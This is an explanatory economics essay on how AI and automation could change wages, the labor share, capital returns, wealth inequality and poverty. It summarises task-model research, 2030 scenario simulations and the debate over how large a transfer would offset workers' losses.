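In the task model, producing anything requires a set of tasks, and firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Making a car, for example, involves design, purchasing, welding and assembly. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) describes two opposing effects when a machine becomes cheaper than people at one of these tasks. The displacement effect lowers pay, because the workers who did the task must compete for the remaining tasks. The productivity effect raises pay, because lower costs let the economy produce more, which requires more of every other task.

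For workers who cannot switch to another kind of work, a simplified version of the model gives

change in pay ≈ change in output − share of their tasks that machines take over

with all three in percent. Suppose workers as a whole receive 60 percent of national output and clerks earn a quarter of all wages. Machines then take over a fifth of the clerks' tasks. Spending on each task is a fixed share of total spending, and firms can buy any number of machines at the same price.

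| Machine's cost compared with clerks' | Clerks' pay | Other workers' pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | −14.6% | +6.8% | +1.5% |
| 90% lower | −5.3% | +18.3% | +12.4% |
| 97% lower | +0.8% | +26.1% | +19.8% |

Clerks lose most when the machine is only a little cheaper than them, because the economy then gains little from using it. They gain only when the machine is almost free. If clerks could move easily into other jobs at the same pay, even the 30 percent saving would raise everybody's wages by about 2 percent. A group's real pay therefore falls only if its members find it hard to change jobs and the savings are modest.

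Other kinds of technical progress displace nobody. When a factory replaces a steam engine with an electric motor, a machine was already doing the work, so no worker loses a task. Companies also invent products and services that require new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks always raise the demand for labor and the labor share. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

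New tasks might not protect workers from AI in the same way. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into much smaller steps, such as reading a sentence or judging whether an answer is good enough. On this view, a new occupation, such as writing instructions for AI systems, only recombines steps that people could already do. If machines can do all the steps, they can do new jobs as soon as somebody invents them.

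### Why average pay could rise

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) asked whether new technology can make the average worker poorer. They compared an economy before a technical improvement with the same economy long afterward, once investment has adjusted. They assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete fully, and that investors supply any amount of capital at a fixed rate of return.

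With one kind of worker and one kind of good, the result follows from simple accounting:

total wages = output − (*r* + *d*) × *K*

Here *K* is the value of the capital, *r* is the return that investors require and *d* is the share of the capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 and produces 100 a year, and *r* and *d* add up to 10 percent. Capital costs 30 a year, which leaves 70 for workers. An invention then raises output to 110 without extra capital. Since the return is fixed, owners still get 30 and workers now get 80.

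The invention also makes further investment worthwhile. If investors add another 200 of capital and output rises to 135, owners get 50 and workers get 85. Workers' pay has risen 21 percent, although their share of output has fallen from 70 to 63 percent. More capital cannot reduce wages here, because investors add it only if it produces at least as much as it costs.

In a model with many kinds of goods and workers, Caselli and Manning found that the average real wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. According to most data, investment goods have become relatively cheaper. At least one group of workers must gain, but most workers could lose, and some might find no demand for their labor at any wage.

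If people can choose their occupations freely, every group gains, because no occupation could attract new workers if it paid worse than the alternatives. Caselli and Manning consider free choice a reasonable approximation over long periods, since the numbers of people in different occupations have changed enormously while relative wages have changed much less. But the result does not apply to a 55-year-old clerk who cannot retrain. Comparing the economy before and long after the change also leaves out the transition, which in Britain's industrial revolution may have lasted for much of a working life or longer.

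The result may not hold if new technology gives companies more power to raise prices, if production depends on a scarce input other than labor, or if investors start to require a higher return. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise the required return.

### When owners of capital get a higher return

In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) suggest that automation permanently raises the return on capital, so part of the gain that would have gone to workers goes to owners instead. Automation increases the demand for capital, but some owners spend their fortunes, make bad investments or leave heirs who waste them. For the economy to hold more capital in total, the surviving fortunes have to grow faster, which requires a higher return.

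In their basic model, the return *r* is given by

*r* − *ρ* = *p* × *σ* × capital share

where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *p* is the yearly chance that a household loses its wealth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The capital share is what owners receive after replacing worn-out machines. If *p* is 5 percent and *σ* is 2, a rise in the capital share from 20 to 30 percent raises the return by one percentage point. That is enough to make large fortunes grow much faster over several decades.

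Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs in the United States. They set the amount of automation to match the fall in the labor share between 1980 and 2014, and assumed that machines did the automated tasks 30 percent more cheaply than people. They compared the results with those of a standard model in which the long-run return is fixed.

| Income group | Change in income, fixed return | Change in income, rising return |
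|---|---|---|
| Below the median | +10% to +18% | −5% to −10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | +10% to +18% | about zero |
| Top 0.1 percent | +10% to +18% | +55% |

With a rising return, wages at the 25th percentile fall by 10 percent, while those at the 95th rise by 7 percent. Households near the bottom gain little from higher returns because they own few assets, mostly safe ones such as bonds.

Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth as a whole has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. In their simulation, automation causes the entire fall in labor's share of income, but they acknowledge that other forces, such as companies' growing power over prices, may have contributed.

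The simulated automation raised productivity by only about 2 percent, so there was little gain to share. AI that made the economy several times more productive could raise low wages even if owners took a large part of the gain. The simulation is therefore a better guide to the effects of modest automation than to those of much larger productivity gains.

### If machines can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can do any work, including physical work through robots, if it has enough computing power. The supply of computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of work that is essential to growth, such as producing food and energy. People may keep doing work that is not essential to growth, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because replacing them would take more computing power than it is worth.

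A worker whose job machines can also do then earns

wage = *A* × computing power needed to do the worker's job

where *A* is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. An employer would not pay more, because a machine would be cheaper. People in the jobs that machines leave alone earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise machines would take those jobs too.

In the long run *A* settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising. The labor share then falls toward zero even if nobody takes a pay cut. For example, if workers earn $15 trillion of a $25 trillion national income, their share is 60 percent. If national income grows to $1,500 trillion and total pay stays the same, their share falls to 1 percent.

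Workers' share of income could take a long time to become negligible. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. That would make the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of about 8 billion people. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, but machines would still have to multiply enormously first.

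Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. If a group of workers left the AI economy and produced everything the old way, they would produce as much as they did before. If the AI economy paid them less than that, the country could produce more by having them leave. Firms in a competitive market would not pass up that gain, so pay in the AI economy must be at least as high as before.

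The argument covers wages as a whole, so individual groups can still lose. A surgeon's pay, for example, includes a premium for a scarce skill, which disappears when a machine can do every part of the job. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power at all, but workers today already earn more because they use computers and other machines. The workers who left would have to take that equipment with them to earn as much as they do now.

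In Korinek and Suh's model, while some tasks still require people, adding machines makes labor relatively scarcer, so wages can rise well above what a worker could produce alone. Once machines can do every task, that extra pay disappears. In the basic version of the model, the wage then falls to what it would be in an economy with no machines, however much the country produces. Wages could also collapse earlier if automation spreads faster than investors can build machines, then recover when investment catches up.

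Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about the transition. If computing power is the main limit on automation, machines take over gradually and total wages rise, but if the main limit is software, a new program can cut the pay of an entire occupation at once.

### A worker who competes with a $5 machine

If a machine could do an hour of someone's work for $5 in today's purchasing power, no employer would pay that person more than $5 an hour for the same work. A full-time year of 2,080 hours would then bring in at most $10,400, which is $5,930 below the official 2025 poverty threshold for one person.

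| Household | Most it could earn at $5 an hour | Official threshold, 2025 | Hourly pay needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | $10,400 | $16,330 | $7.85 |
| One adult, two children | $10,400 | $25,590 | $12.30 |
| Two working adults, two children | $20,800 | $32,970 | $7.93 |

These workers would be poor by an absolute standard despite working full time, which is rare in the United States today. In 2025 even a worker at the 10th percentile of wages earned $14.56 an hour, nearly three times the $5 these workers would earn. A legal minimum wage would not solve the problem, because an employer who had to pay more than $5 would use the machine instead.

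The limit applies only where customers do not care who does the work. People might pay extra for a human singer, waiter or therapist. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines whether this preference could keep labor's share of income high. Consumers who have more machine-made goods than they can use might spend most of their extra income on things that only people can provide. Even a mild preference for human work could then keep labor's share high, because the number of machines can grow while the number of people stays much the same.

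The essay nevertheless concludes that the labor share will probably fall toward zero. Rich people may spend their money on other scarce things, such as natural beaches, or on goods whose value depends on having more than a rival, such as weapons and lawyers. Their time is also limited, so going to a concert means giving up some better machine-made entertainment. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent of American GDP, so this kind of work would have to grow enormously to support most of today's workers, and a few star performers could take most of the money.

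### Why cheaper machines need not mean lower real pay

If machines keep getting cheaper, the worker's pay keeps falling, but so do the prices of what the worker buys. Suppose the machine's hourly cost halves, so the worker's hourly pay falls from $5 to $2.50. If everything in the shops is also machine-made and costs half as much, $2.50 buys what $5 did before.

The outcome is worse if some prices do not fall. In this example, the worker spends a third of a fixed budget on something scarce, and the price of everything else halves.

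| Price of the scarce third | Hourly pay in today's purchasing power | Full-time year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | $5.00 | $10,400 |
| Stays the same | $3.75 | $7,800 |
| Doubles | $2.50 | $5,200 |

Real pay can therefore fall only if workers' living costs depend on something scarce that machines do not make cheaper. In the earlier example, the clerks' living costs depended on the labor of other workers, whose pay had gone up. In Moll and colleagues' simulation, the low-paid workers' living costs depended on capital, whose owners received a higher return.

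Natural resources could have the same effect. *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2022) describes a result by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that when production also requires land or other limited resources, workers can lose from new technology even in the long run unless government intervenes. As machines and the labor they replace become abundant, the scarce resource becomes more valuable, and its owners gain. Henry George made much the same argument about land in 1879.

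Restrepo expects this effect to be limited, because AI would also help people find more energy and make better use of land. Even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, which would help a worker who owns land but not one who rents.

According to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income. They do not expect this share to rise much soon, but think it could eventually approach 100 percent if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Workers would then have to outbid machine owners for land and energy, though this may not happen for a long time.

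### Who would own the machines

If wages become a negligible part of income, a household's living standard will depend mostly on what it owns. Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because, when rich people bought more machines, each machine became less useful without more workers to operate it, so returns fell and wages rose. A review of 77 studies supports this view, finding that capital has not easily substituted for labor in the United States.

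Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Adding machines would no longer raise wages, and returns on capital would stay high even as machines multiplied. Income would then become as unequally distributed as capital, which is much less equally shared than pay. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent owned no stocks.

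The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from zero to one, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. Trammell and Patel suggest that with full automation, the income coefficient could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

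Owning a home would give poorer families limited protection. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house does not help produce robots or computing power. Owners would still avoid rent, which matters more for staying out of poverty than for keeping up with the rich.

Small differences in returns would widen the wealth gap over time. Suppose one family has $100,000 that earns 5 percent a year after inflation, another has $10 million that earns 8 percent, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the first has $1.15 million and the second has $469 million. The richer family's wealth has grown from 100 times the poorer family's to about 400 times. The poorer family is still more than 11 times richer than before, but a family that started with nothing would still have nothing.

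Today, a person with no inheritance can build up capital by saving from wages. After full automation, there might be little pay to save from, and someone who lost or spent their capital could hardly replace it. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Countries would have to agree on the tax, since robot factories could move to wherever taxes are lowest.

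In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that the labor share would fall to zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Unlimited growth would require investors to earn an adequate return on each additional machine, however many already existed. If land or energy ran short, the return would eventually fall too low and investment would level off. The capital share might then settle at 60 to 80 percent.

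Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If an AI chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and investors require 3 percent on top, it has to earn 33 percent of its price every year. Albrecht doubts that returns could stay that high forever. But the chip loses value largely because better or cheaper ones appear, so the next investor gets more computing power for the same money. The higher required return therefore does not necessarily make computing power more expensive.

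Even if the capital share settled at 70 percent, total pay could rise if output grew enough. Low-paid workers' share of that pay would depend on which tasks machines had taken over.

Albrecht's other objection is that a capital tax would hurt workers while wages still mattered. If investors insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half of their return, capital has to earn 10 percent before tax. Investors would build fewer machines until the remaining ones earned that much, and workers with less equipment would produce and earn less. An international agreement would not prevent this, because investors could save less instead of moving their money abroad.

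This objection has less force for people who earn no wages. They could gain from a capital tax if government gave them the revenue, even if the tax made the economy somewhat smaller. The objection also weakens as machines take over more work, because investment then raises wages less. The size of the loss depends on how much less people would save, which Albrecht assumes rather than measures in the basic model. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel point to a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, as a way to redistribute without discouraging saving.

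### People with neither wages nor capital

Most of these models leave out the people whose poverty is hardest to reduce through growth. Everyone in Moll and colleagues' model works. Korinek and Suh's basic model has one representative household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so a fall in wages cannot make one family poor while another gets rich. Neither model includes disabled people without savings or unpaid carers.

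By the models' logic, a household with neither wages nor property has no market income, however much national output grows. The rise in average wages that Caselli and Manning predict would not help it directly, and neither would Restrepo's lower limit on total pay.

Growth can reach such a household only through lower prices, private help or government. Lower prices help it little if its benefits are adjusted to keep the same purchasing power. Suppose a disabled person receives $12,000 a year in a country where average income is $80,000. If average income grows tenfold in real terms and the benefit only keeps up with prices, the recipient can buy as much as before, but the benefit falls from 15 percent of average income to 1.5 percent.

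Richer relatives could help, but poor people often have poor relatives. Charities might have much more to give, since Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income. But they expect those that commit to spending slowly to grow fastest.

Full automation could also eliminate the earnings of many people who now support themselves. Some of the quarter of Americans without wealth are young people who have borrowed against their future wages, for instance to pay for college. If machines drove down the pay for their skills, these people would still have the debt but not the earnings they expected.

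Restrepo mentions two ways to provide income to people who cannot sell their labor. Government could tax the owners of computing power and pay everyone an income, or it could treat computing power as a public resource and share the returns, much as Alaska does with its oil fund.

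## Projections of AI growth and the size of the transfer needed

The amount of government help that people without wages or capital would need depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how much of that growth goes to workers. Two calculations published in September 2026 estimate both. One simulates the US economy up to 2030, and the other calculates how large a transfer would keep workers' total income from falling.

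### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues built the simulation in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The simulation is a version of the task model.

The simulation has two groups of workers. About 62 percent are in what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest include cooks, cleaners, home health aides, drivers, farmworkers and builders. In the simulation, AI can speed up or take over tasks only in the cognitive group.

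In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 2 percent a year without AI and the labor share stays at 60 percent. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's work tasks, and that people used it about a tenth of the time on those tasks. The scenarios differ in how much these two figures change by 2030. They are sets of assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

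| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each of them | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

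Displaced workers also find it harder to change occupations in the more disruptive scenarios. In normal times, an hour a worker spends looking for a job in the other group is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in their own. The figure drops to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
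| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
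| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Other wages rise because the two kinds of work depend on each other. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the scenarios, gives the example of construction. If AI produces designs and permits faster, more projects can start, and they need more builders. Office workers cannot quickly become builders, so builders' pay goes up.

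In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger instead of 60 percent of the smaller one. Owners of capital receive nearly the whole gain. The combined pay of cognitive workers drops by 31 percent, and that of all other workers rises by nearly the same amount.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI and fed the answers into the model. The median outcome was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. According to Anthropic, about one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario.

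### Who would gain and lose near the poverty line

Korinek and colleagues do not estimate poverty, so any conclusion about it must be inferred from their figures for pay and jobs. The clearest gains would go to low-paid manual and care workers. A family of four with one full-time worker at the 2025 10th-percentile wage of $14.56 an hour earns about $30,300 a year, which is below the official poverty line of $32,970. A 33.6 percent raise would bring that to about $40,500.

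Some low-paid workers lose too, however. The cognitive group includes all sales and office work, so it contains cashiers and receptionists as well as lawyers. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, counted 37.1 million workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. Most could probably change jobs, but 6.1 million would find it hard because they have little saved, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are few other jobs. Most of these are clerical and administrative workers, and 86 percent are women. A receptionist raising children alone could be poor within months of being laid off.

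Regional regressions by Hoynes and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how higher unemployment and higher low-end wages would affect poverty. Using their coefficients for 1980 to 2003, a rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 11.9 percent would add about 5 percentage points to the official poverty rate among people under 65. A one-third rise in low wages, with the median wage unchanged, would subtract about 3 points. In the substantial scenario, each effect is about half a point, so they would roughly cancel out.

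The increase in the extreme scenario is probably too large, because the newly unemployed would, on average, have earned more before losing their jobs than those laid off in past recessions. But the regression data include nothing like either change, so even the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

People without work gain nothing directly from these wage changes. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that this is an old problem with a known solution. At any given time most Americans have no job, and welfare programs already support many of them. In his view, more productive technology makes these programs easier to afford. That is plausible, but growth alone does not make the programs more generous.

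### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The extreme scenario's wage figures depend heavily on how quickly employers cut pay. In the main version, the gap between actual pay for cognitive work and the level at which everyone could keep a job halves each year.

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay adjusts at once | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
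| Main version | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
| Pay adjusts very slowly | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

The slow version is more dangerous for a family with one earner and no savings. A median earner would still have some income after a 42 percent pay cut, but a laid-off worker has none until benefits start or they find a new job.

The supply of capital matters as much. If investors are slow to build data centers and other equipment, the owners of existing capital can charge more for it, and the average wage in the extreme scenario falls by 9.2 percent instead of rising by 9.7 percent. If capital is available without limit at the old rate of return, the average wage rises by 30.1 percent.

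Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but saves little money. It combines the abilities, use and productivity gains of the substantial scenario with the automation share, lack of new tasks and slow job search of the extreme scenario, and adds a limited supply of capital. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Fully making up cognitive workers' lost income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

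In the model, all workers in a group earn the same wage, so it cannot show what happens to the lowest-paid tenth. A displaced accountant who becomes an electrician also earns an electrician's full pay immediately, although in reality people who change occupations usually start lower. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) separates kinds of labor by their relation to AI and finds a wider spread in pay. In that paper's model, pay grows faster than GDP for people whose work is essential for building AI and falls for people whom AI replaces.

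The model also leaves out robots. This omission matters most for the poor, because manual workers gain only as long as machines cannot do manual work. Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030 largely for this reason. Even without robots, part of the gain would fade, because in the long run displaced workers move into the better-paid group and everyone in the model earns the same wage.

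The model also does not account for job losses reducing spending and causing further layoffs, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out. Some economists who reviewed the work, however, doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### A formula for the transfer

The economist Alex Tabarrok asked how much government would have to pay workers to keep their total income from falling below its path without AI. He explains the calculation in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*. Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so the transfer needed after *T* years, as a share of GDP, is

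transfer = *s*₀ × ((1 + *g*₀) ÷ (1 + *g*₁))^*T* − *s*₁

Here *s*₀ and *g*₀ are the labor share and the growth rate of GDP per person without AI, and *s*₁ and *g*₁ are the same two numbers with AI. The first term is what workers would have earned without AI, as a share of the larger economy with AI. If the result is negative, workers earn more with AI than without it and need no transfer.

If the economy grew 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, then after ten years the economy without AI would be (1.02 ÷ 1.10)^10, or 47 percent, of the size of the one with AI. The labor share could therefore fall from 60 percent to 28 percent (0.47 × 60) before workers as a whole earned less than they would have without AI.

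Tabarrok applied the formula to three views of AI. The pessimistic view follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace relatively few tasks and reduce the cost of those tasks only slightly. The techno-optimistic view follows Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| View | Growth with AI | Labor share that keeps total pay whole | Labor share after ten years | Transfer, share of GDP |
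|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 48.9% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 28.2% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

(The rounded figures in the pessimist's row give 2.8 percent, and Tabarrok reports 2.7.)

Tabarrok finds the last row the most surprising, because workers receive less than a quarter of national income, yet a transfer of about 5 percent of GDP would make up their loss. The figure of 5.3 percent sounds small partly because GDP would be so much larger by then, and the transfer equals 19 percent of what workers would have earned without AI. Before the transfer, their total pay per head of population would be about the same as today's, even though output per person would have multiplied by 2.6 over the decade. The transfer would only raise their income to what it would have been without AI, so owners of capital would still receive the entire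 gain from AI.

### If growth is slower

The formula makes redistribution look easy mainly when growth is very fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7 percent a year would double output in 15 years. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, and their doubts are about the rest of the economy. Double-digit growth would require firms in every industry to automate quickly, people to keep spending on what machines make instead of on scarce goods and human services, and enough customers for the extra output.

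Many economists expect slower growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which closed in February 2026, economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, with robots that could do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that case, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year. In the same scenario, the richest tenth of Americans would own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, and 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work, down from 62.6 percent in 2025.

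At 3.5 percent growth for ten years, the labor share could fall to 52 percent before workers as a whole lost income. At 4.5 percent growth, it could fall to 47 percent. If it fell to 22.9 percent at that growth rate, the transfer would have to be 24 percent of GDP instead of 5.3 percent.

The labor share is unlikely to collapse while growth stays ordinary, because machines that took over most work would normally save a lot of money and so raise growth. But this could happen to some degree if AI replaced many workers and saved little. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labor share collapses without faster growth.

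### The dispute over 9 percent of GDP

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income does not fall, so no transfer is needed to maintain it. Replacing the income that cognitive workers lose would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Without AI, these workers would receive 62.4 percent of labor income, or 37 percent of GDP. With AI, their income is 31 percent lower. That loss equals 11.6 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, or 8.8 percent of the larger GDP with AI.

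Korinek and colleagues compare this with the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The country could afford it, because the gain in GDP is almost three times the loss. But they write that no government has ever paid transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. When Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs in parts of the United States, most of the people affected never received compensation.

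Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that this makes the problem look too hard. He argues, among other things, that occupations can shrink without layoffs, as when an accountant retires and a young person who might have replaced them trains as a nurse. Retirements could absorb the decline over ten years, as he says, but not by 2030. If careers last 40 years, about 9 percent of workers retire in three and a half years, while cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent in the extreme scenario.

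He also proposes replacing some taxes on labor with taxes on consumption, which owners of capital pay too. When workers receive 45 percent of income and do about 45 percent of the spending, moving a dollar of tax from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also see reason to rethink taxes on labor, because revenue from them may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculate how similar changes would affect federal debt.

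But the tax shift is poorly targeted at the people who lose. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would earn only about 43 percent of all wages, so they would get roughly 1.2 of the 2.75 percent, and the rest would go to workers whose pay had already jumped.

A consumption tax could also hurt people who have no wages. Household spending is about two-thirds of US GDP, so a tax worth 5 percent of GDP would add roughly 7 percent to prices. Someone living on $12,000 a year would lose about $800 of purchasing power unless their benefits rose to match. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed workers would still need payments and mentions transfers to people without labor income.

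Finally, he argues that governments have paid large sums quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. These cases show that a government can find the money. But Britain paid only once, to people with political influence, and the American expansion was temporary, while cognitive workers would need 9 percent of GDP every year until they found comparable work.

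The American benefit system has also responded weakly to recent job losses. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, which researchers blame on differences in state rules.

Tabarrok reran the three scenarios over ten years and found that only the modest one would require a transfer to offset a loss in total labor income. That run extends well past 2030, so it assumes that robots will not automate manual work for several more years.

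### Total pay and poverty

Total pay can stay the same even when some workers lose a lot of income. Suppose ten people each earn $40,000. Five then lose their jobs, and the pay of the other five doubles. Total pay is still $400,000, so the transfer under the formula is zero, but half the group now has no earnings.

The formula also leaves out people who had no pay to begin with, so it gives the same answer no matter how many of them there are.

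Relative poverty can rise even when no household's income falls. Suppose five households have incomes of $20,000, $32,000, $60,000, $90,000 and $200,000. If the poverty line is half the median income, it is $30,000, and one household is poor. If the top three incomes then rise by a third and the others stay the same, the median becomes $80,000 and the poverty line $40,000, so two households are poor.

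In the extreme scenario, relative poverty could fall even though people on fixed benefits gained nothing. If the median household depends on office work, its income may fall while a cleaner's rises, and the relative poverty line would fall with the median.

Ending absolute poverty would cost far less than compensating cognitive workers, many of whom are well paid. In 2025, giving every officially poor person $16,330, the poverty threshold for someone living alone, would have cost about $563 billion. That is more than enough to lift them all above the official line, because larger families need less per person. The total equals 1.3 percent of the $44.4 trillion GDP that Anthropic gives for the extreme scenario. Job losses would increase the number of poor people, and some recipients would work less, but even three times that sum would be under 4 percent of that GDP.

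A payment to everyone costs much more. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines how productive AI would have to become for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, that share would give each of today's 266 million American adults about $18,400 a year. Strong competition among AI companies would make the payment harder to fund by leaving less profit to tax, but it would also lower the prices poor households pay.

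## What tax and benefit rules would do with faster growth

Faster growth would make it easier for the United States to end absolute poverty, but tax and benefit rules would determine how much of the new income reached poor households. Some redistribution would happen without new laws, because the income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes. Other rules would shrink benefits relative to the economy. In July 2026, Dynan and colleagues estimated what 30 years of faster growth would do to the federal budget if Congress changed nothing.

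### Four scenarios over 30 years

Dynan and colleagues started from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the cost of its plans. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then added scenarios with faster growth in total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

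| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | +16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | +16% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Job losses, with new jobs appearing | 0.5 points | +16% | The richest fifth | about 126% |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | +35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

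In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. In the fourth, the unemployment rate ends up 2 percentage points higher and the share of adults working or looking for work 4 points lower.

Debt falls further when the gains are unequal because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but the same debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly than pay. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 15 percent on the new capital income. If the richest fifth received the same gains partly as pay, debt would be only 81 percent of GDP.

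Lower debt would make it easier for Congress to help poor people, but would not raise their incomes by itself. In the last three scenarios, nobody outside the richest fifth gets any of the extra market income, so absolute poverty would be no lower than without AI. Relative poverty would stay about the same because median income would not change. People who lost their jobs could become poor by either measure.

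### Benefits that fall behind incomes

In the shared-gains scenario, debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than CBO projects. Most of that difference, 30 points, comes from program spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP.

Social Security is the largest example. A new retiree's benefit depends on average wages, but after that it rises only with prices. A benefit that starts at 40 percent of the average wage would fall to 33 percent of it after 20 years if wages grew 1 percent a year faster than prices, and to 22 percent if they grew 3 percent faster. Faster growth could therefore raise relative poverty a great deal, though it would not raise absolute poverty.

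The link to wages protects new retirees only if wages grow. In the fourth scenario, all the extra income goes to capital, so the link would not help new retirees. People who had spent years without work would also get smaller pensions, because the benefit formula counts past earnings.

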